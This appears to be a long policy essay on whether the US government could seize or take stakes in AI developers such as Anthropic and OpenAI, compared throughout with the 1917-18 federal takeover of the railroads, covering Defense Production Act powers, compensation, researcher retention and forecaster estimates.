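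Much depends on whether the government is asking for a product the company already sells. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was ordering the same model, with the same capabilities, on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of its service and that it did not sell an unrestricted version to anyone. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favors the government here.

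A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its refusals would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies have claimed that the DPA can force companies to make things they do not ordinarily make. Baker replies that if Congress meant that, it should have said so clearly. The Supreme Court has also grown suspicious of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws, and recently struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs on those grounds. The government could point out that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could raise the First Amendment, arguing that training a model involves editorial choices, but courts have not settled whether it does.

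Even on the widest reading, a DPA order would fall short of what Wilson did to the railroads, because Anthropic would keep its managers and its revenue. McAdoo could replace a railroad's managers and collect its receipts because the government had taken possession of it, and the DPA's power to take property lapsed in 1953.

The threat can still work without a seizure. Refusing a DPA order is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and immediately go to court. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat changed Anthropic's behavior. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that no American AI company had received before, according to TBPN Digest. Rozenshtein finds this label hard to reconcile with a DPA order, which would rest on the claim that the military could not do without Anthropic's technology.

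Later in 2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, another Anthropic model, over a reported way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review describes officials, AI companies and cloud providers improvising the decision, and says it remained unclear who had the authority to make it. The episode shows that officials can influence a model's release without owning or operating its developer, but it is weak evidence about seizure because the government did not take possession of anything.

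Unlike the railroad clause, the DPA also needs regular renewal. Congress let it lapse in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records a later extension to September 30, 2026. In August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) proposed extending it to December 11 through a stopgap spending bill. President Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* shows the administration still using the act in October. The act therefore appears to have been renewed, but only until December 11.

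A longer extension would not necessarily restore the power to take property. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend the act by five years and change parts of it. In a separate rewrite submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026), none of the four title headings mentions requisition. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, if the act lapses again, agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority status, although they can arguably still place priority orders under some existing ones.

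### Paying the owners

In the steel case, Justice William Douglas reasoned that only Congress can authorize the seizure of a business, because the government must compensate the owners and only Congress can provide the money. Wilson's experience fits this reasoning. He took the railroads first, but within days he had to ask Congress for the owners' guarantee.

*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) proposes giving the AI companies' owners "$20 and bus fare". The Fifth Amendment would not allow that, however dangerous the companies are. It is difficult, though, to work out just compensation for a company that loses money.

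The railroads' standard return does not give a usable answer, because it was an average of past operating income, and jhallard describes the leading AI developers as far from profitable. As an illustration, take an invented developer that loses $30 billion, $40 billion and $50 billion in three successive years. In billions of dollars, the average is:

(−30 − 40 − 50) ÷ 3 = −40

If applied literally, the formula would make the shareholders pay the government $40 billion a year for taking over their company. A smaller average loss would reduce the payment, but any average loss would make the rent negative.

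The compensation formula worked for the railroads because most had steady profits, so past income was a reasonable guide to what the owners were giving up. Investors in an AI developer, however, are paying for profits they expect later. The 1918 act made an exception for railroads whose recent improvements had not yet paid off. An AI developer that is building data centers for future models could argue that the same is true of nearly its whole business.

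A court would more likely start from market value. In early 2026, jhallard put the leading developers' valuations at about 25 times their revenue. At that multiple, the invented developer would be worth $1 trillion if it had revenue of $40 billion a year. If the government took temporary possession and paid 6 percent of that value a year, about what the railroads earned on their investment in 1916, the rent would be $60 billion a year. This is again only an illustration, and a court might choose a very different multiple or rate. But the two methods differ by $100 billion a year for the same company, while the railroads' entire rent was under $1 billion a year in the dollars of the time.

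The government could argue that the market price was speculative, while the owners could argue that the government's own threats had pushed the price down and that the government should not profit from them.

The government might also have to cover losses while it ran the company. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken a coal mine under the Fifth Amendment when it seized the mine during the Second World War to prevent a strike. The Court required the government to compensate the company for a wage increase the government had imposed, but the justices disagreed about whether the government must bear all the losses of a business it takes over. The sum in dispute was a few thousand dollars, but for an AI developer it could be tens of billions.

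None of this makes seizure unlawful. Congress could set a compensation formula, as it did in 1918, and let dissatisfied owners sue. But it would be committing the Treasury to paying an amount that nobody could reliably estimate beforehand.

### Federal shares in AI companies

The main proposals of 2026 would give the government part ownership of AI companies without making it run them, whereas Wilson took control of the railroads without taking ownership. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50 percent of AI firms' stock. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (Somin 2026) argues that this would violate the Fifth Amendment and give the government dangerous control over a vital industry.

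Whether Somin is right about the Fifth Amendment depends partly on whether the plan is a tax, because the government does not compensate people for taxes. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, calls it one. But a levy of half the stock of a few named companies looks much more like taking specific property than an ordinary income tax does. The railroad takeover doesn't help settle this question because the railroads' shareholders kept all their stock.

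His worry about control is easier to assess. The bill would reportedly give the government voting shares and seats on company boards. With half the votes, it could block most decisions and have a large say in choosing the managers, who would still run the company. The Railroad Administration, by contrast, owned no railroad stock but could overrule every railroad board in the country.

The Trump administration has pursued a federal stake through negotiation, opening talks with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026 to share the gains from AI, and the American Action Forum cites reports that the company might donate shares to start it. Trump has also spoken of partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in which the government would share the profits. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026)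 criticizes Trump's supporters for welcoming federal stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

A voluntary gift of shares would raise no compensation problem, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation only for property that the government takes. The gift would be harder to call voluntary if officials had first threatened the company with the DPA. The railroad owners faced a milder form of this pressure when they decided whether to sign the government's contract, since they had already lost possession of their lines.

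Neither approach seems to have produced a federal stake in an AI developer so far. *What AI nationalization could really look like* considers the Sanders bill unlikely to pass in its current form. In November, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) was still comparing ways the government might own parts of AI companies, asking which would share the financial gains and which would improve public oversight.

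The federal government already holds stakes in other industries. In June, Fortune (2026) cited a Cato Institute estimate that it held such stakes in roughly 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel. By November, Klaassen (2026) put the number at 40 in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of stake. Klaassen describes these holdings as attempts to gain control with no exit strategy. The 1918 act gave the government far more control over the railroads than a minority stake would, but it set a deadline for returning them.

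## Whether government operation of AI developers would resemble the railroad case

Even if Congress authorized a takeover and funded compensation for the owners, the government would have to run the companies. The railroad case suggests it could, since the USRA kept the trains running for 26 months and then returned the railroads to their owners. Applying that experience to AI assumes that combining rival developers would reduce waste, that their staff would stay and keep working, and that the government would eventually return the companies.

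### Pooling computing power

Several companies train large models at the same time, at great expense, to make similar products. In their August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders list ending these "perpetually dueling training runs" as one benefit of public ownership. They would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, and the data centers would operate like public utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. The government could then decide how much training was worth its cost.

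The proposal applies only if investors give up on the companies, which had not happened by November. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) puts Anthropic's target valuation for its stock market debut at $1.4 trillion.

The railroad case offers some support for pooling. Opening the Chicago and New York terminals to every line relieved congestion, although unified operation saved much less money than McAdoo had promised. Computing power would probably be easier to share than research. According to jhallard, a developer that receives a competitor's chips knows immediately how to use them, and the government could turn over an existing data center to a new user within weeks. Improvements in training methods are harder to transfer because they often depend on the design of a particular model.

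Wilson took the railroads' terminals and warehouses along with the tracks. AI developers, however, buy much of their computing power from cloud companies, under contracts that jhallard values at billions or tens of billions of dollars. A government that took over only Anthropic would in many cases get a contract to use a data center, not the data center itself. It would have to keep paying the bills or take over the cloud company as well.

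Whether duplicate training runs are wasteful depends on how different they are. Schneier and Sanders regard the leading models as basically commodities. In jhallard's experience, nobody has a reliable recipe for a better model, so developers make bets and are often surprised by the results. OpenAI's early investment in models that reason through problems, for example, still showed in its math and science scores years later.

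Suppose three developers each try a different method, and each method independently has a one-in-three chance of working. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70 percent

An agency that picked one of the three developers would save two-thirds of the cost, but its chance of success would fall to 33 percent. It could instead pay for all three methods itself, but it would save very little. If all three developers were using the same method, and would succeed or fail together, picking one would save two-thirds of the cost without lowering the chance of success.

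Adam Thierer, writing in June 2026 for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects officials to choose badly when deciding which companies and technical approaches to support. He also expects companies to compete for officials' favor instead of for customers. He points out that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. His main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. President Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of fixing the board, and Kahn concluded that it protected existing airlines so much that the only remedy was to abolish it.

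The airline board regulated private companies for decades, so it is weak evidence about the government operating an industry for two years. Thierer's U.S. Steel example is more direct. The Trump administration used its special share in the company to stop it from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The railroad case provides another direct example, because the USRA assigned standard freight cars to companies that didn't want them. A standard design at least made sense for boxcars, because the technology had settled, but an agency that committed to one design for AI models could find it out of date within a year.

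### Keeping the researchers

Most railroad managers and workers stayed in their jobs under federal control. The government raised wages substantially, and it ran nearly every line, so there were few other railroads to move to. They also kept doing familiar work, moving much the same freight over the same tracks.

An AI developer that only kept its existing product running would soon fall behind. Schneier and Sanders write that models lose their value within months, and jhallard expects a model the government obtained to fall behind the leaders within a quarter. To stay at the frontier, the government would need the people who build the next model.

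Researchers at AI developers can leave, and those in California can join a competitor at any time because the state does not enforce non-compete agreements. Many of the most important researchers are already rich and chose their employer for its mission. Much of what they know is unwritten, so the government could not seize it along with the company's files. jhallard concludes that coercion could leave the government in control of a company that had lost its lead, and illustrates this with an invented dispute with Anthropic.

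In this scenario, the government first obtains Claude on its own terms, then finds that Claude refuses work it associates with autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. After a legal fight, the government compels Anthropic to train a version without the refusals. The staff comply but take twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave over the next month, probably starting with researchers who work on making models behave as intended, and the company has to reorganize to cover for them. Investors lower their valuation of the company because of the political risk, and it struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees the company's commitments in return for board seats, and adds security clearances and reporting requirements that slow the work further. Employees who came for the money then leave too, and so do customers.

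Each step is plausible, but the scenario is not evidence that events would go this way. jhallard's best real example is Meta, which hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up by early 2026. This shows that money alone doesn't create a leading team, but not that government pressure would break up an existing one.

The scenario also leaves Anthropic's competitors free to hire its staff. If the government took over every American frontier developer at once, as Wilson took over nearly every railroad, unhappy researchers would have no other frontier developer in the country to join. They could still retire, do other work or go abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could use export controls to keep a company from moving its chips overseas, and could block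 the financial transactions a move would require. Neither measure would stop an individual researcher from taking a job in London. A takeover could also push some researchers out, because a meaningful share of the staff hold visas and might not qualify for security clearances.

Schneier and Sanders's plan would make this worse by bringing the highest salaries into line with the civil service and letting anyone dissatisfied go elsewhere. Even generous pay might not be enough. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, calls the workforce the biggest hurdle for government-built AI and rejects the idea that agencies could attract and keep leading experts just by offering more money. But Lockwood was criticizing a plan to recruit new experts, and keeping an existing team may be easier.

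AI developers are also becoming more like railroads in some respects. They depend on land, power supplies and buildings full of chips, which remain when employees leave. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading developers' code and doing a growing share of their research. jhallard expected automation to reach support, operations and finance jobs first and software engineering next, and considered it an open question whether it would reach the core researchers. A company that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but if it relied on 15 executives supervising automated research, it would be more like a defense contractor, which the government has decades of experience dealing with. On this reasoning, a government that waited could gain control with much less damage.

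The data centers alone probably don't change much, because chips are of little use without people who know what to train on them. Automated research matters more, because a government that seized an AI system capable of doing the research would be seizing much of the workforce. But automation would also make any interruption more damaging. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month disruption would prevent as much progress as a 30-month disruption would have before. The few people the company still needed might also have more bargaining power than the 200 had.

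How much it matters if a company falls behind depends on why the government took it over. Wilson wanted more freight moved, so a takeover that slowed the trains would have failed. A takeover meant to secure the best tools for cyberwarfare would likewise fail if the company fell behind. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. A government that took this view might accept slower progress or even want it, as long as foreign developers did not take the lead.

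### Giving the companies back

Wilson returned the railroads even though the 1918 act's time limit on federal control, which would start only once a peace treaty was ratified, had not begun. The system was losing money, and the public was tired of wartime controls.

A government that took over an AI developer could return most of the company as the railroads were returned, giving shareholders back control of the business, including its buildings, contracts and brand. But the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in computer files, so the government could return them and still keep a perfect copy, which it could not do with a railroad's tracks.

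Congress could order officials to delete every copy, but the company would have trouble checking that they had done so. The government and the railroad companies argued for years about the condition of the railroads' property, even though it was steel and timber that both sides could see. Training methods would be harder still to give back. Hines could order the scattered freight cars back to their owners' tracks, but if the government had pooled the developers' research, each company's staff would have learned the others' secrets.

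Copied weights would matter less over time because models go out of date quickly. For the same reason, the 1918 promise to return property in substantially the same condition would be almost worthless to an AI developer. A company that got back an unchanged two-year-old model would have lost its place in the market. To fully restore the owners' position, the government would have to return a company that was still competitive, which it could not guarantee.

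It is also unclear what would mark the end of an AI emergency. The war that led to federal control of the railroads ended with an armistice. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington toward a takeover of AI developers: a model with dangerous new abilities, a major advance that officials learned about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. None of these has an obvious end, and military dependence would probably deepen with time.

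The government's recent record as a shareholder is not very reassuring. Klaassen contrasts its stakes in 40 companies with earlier bailouts, and FPRI's *America Incorporated* (2025) likewise describes the interventions of the Second World War and 2008 as temporary responses to emergencies. The new stakes may well outlast the administration that acquired them. Mueller's *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026) reports that progressives looking ahead to the 2028 election are already considering how to use the stakes for their own goals. DeHaven's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (2026) quotes a former Biden adviser who wants to make industrial policy a permanent institution.

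Datta, in *Evaluating a new tool*, explains why a government should plan its exit before it invests in a company. A government that owns shares has a reason to protect their value, for instance by steering contracts to the company or holding back a competitor with better technology. Datta would therefore settle the terms of sale in advance and make the sale as automatic as possible. The government's shares could be sold first when the company goes public, or they could be sold once the company reaches a production target.

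The comparison with the railroads has limits, because holding shares is much cheaper than running an industry. The government owed rent to the railroads' owners, which gave it a reason to end federal control, but shares cost little to keep and might rise in value. A full takeover of an AI developer would be closer to the railroad case, since large losses or a large rent would create some pressure to get out. But Congress would be wise to set a fixed end date, which it could extend by a vote, rather than tie the end of control to an event that might never happen.

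### Soft nationalization

The government may gain control of AI developers gradually instead of through a full takeover. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) introduced its title term for this process, in which the government gains influence one measure at a time as its security concerns grow. The paper lists thirteen groups of measures, from mild to severe. Officials might begin by requiring reports on new models, then station permanent representatives inside the companies, require approval for large training runs, appoint board members, and finally control who may buy the product. At some point in such a sequence, regulation becomes hard to distinguish from nationalization.

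Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke give three reasons to expect lesser measures instead of a single government project. Policymakers would worry that a takeover would remove the competition behind the American lead in AI. The companies are also enormous, and developers such as Google's are closely tied to the rest of their parent company's business. Finally, the government could probably get what it wants without a takeover. Cheng and Katzke treat full nationalization as a last resort and do not recommend any of the measures they describe.

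The argument about size is weaker than it looks because it mainly concerns the cost of buying the companies, and the government ran the railroads without buying them. Federal control therefore falls between the two categories that Cheng and Katzke use. Porcaro also thinks the government might be able to seize Anthropic for much less than its target valuation.

A commenter on the article objected that the other obstacles would hardly matter if the government became frightened enough of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The railroad case partly supports this objection, because in 1917 the government went from relying on the voluntary War Board to taking possession of the lines within nine months.

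A Cairo Review article describes soft nationalization as "already underway" and predicts that it will proceed in stages. Officials would first gain information through reports and tests, then a say over some training and releases, and then a close working relationship with developers through classified projects and secure facilities. A formal takeover would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. As evidence, the article cites a June 2026 executive order that created a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to new models before release. The order rejected mandatory licensing, although AI executives reportedly felt that the government expected them to cooperate.

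This is a very broad use of "nationalization". The ICC's prewar power to cap railroad rates was stronger than early access to a model under a voluntary scheme, yet few people would say the government had nationalized the railroads by 1916. The term is more useful for the later stages, when officials would decide what a company may train and whom it may sell to.

### What forecasters expect

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports estimates of how likely these possibilities are. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in a three-hour online workshop. The organizers asked them to imagine that an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035, and to estimate the probability that a government-led project would build it. In principle, a research team would achieve as much in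 one week with this system as in ten weeks without AI help. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model to use as it wished.

The average estimate was 34 percent, which the participants divided among five forms of project:

| Form | Average estimate | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government coordinates two or more labs, public or private |
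| Private contractor | 9% | One company does the work under a voluntary contract |
| Government lab | 4% | One government lab does the work from start to finish |
| Nationalization | 4% | One company starts the work and one government lab finishes it |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | The government forces one company to do the work |

The 4 percent for nationalization covers only a government takeover of an AI developer during the final project. A takeover before the project began would count as a government lab. A takeover after the model was finished would not count at all, though two participants thought this more likely than a takeover midway. A takeover of several developers at once, the closest match to 1917, would count as a consortium. The participants' comments suggest they mostly pictured consortia as a way to draw on expertise across the industry, so probably only a small part of the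 14 percent for consortia represents seizures.

The estimates are also very uncertain. The forecasters averaged 28 percent for a government-led project and the policy experts 40 percent. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90 percent confident would contain an ideally informed forecaster's answer, and these ranges averaged 11 to 61 percent. Discussion did little to reduce the participants' disagreement.

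Three of them thought the political climate ruled out nationalization. That judgment has looked less secure since the events of 2026, although the main proposals since then have been for shares in the companies rather than government operation. One participant also warned that employees might resign in protest, which is close to jhallard's argument.

To inform the forecasts, the organizers compiled 35 American innovations, including the computer and the atomic bomb, and sorted them into five overlapping groups. The government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects but only 23 percent of past AI developments. Weighting the groups equally gave an estimate of 59 percent for a government-led project. Eight participants raised their forecasts in response to the data, but the final average remained far below 59 percent.

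One participant took the absence of nationalization from these cases as a reason to think it unlikely. But the list records who first developed each technology, and the organizers left out railways because the technology originated abroad. Even if they had included railways, the list would not have shown who ran the American ones in 1918. The workshop therefore did not test its forecasts against the railroad takeover or any similar seizure of an established industry.
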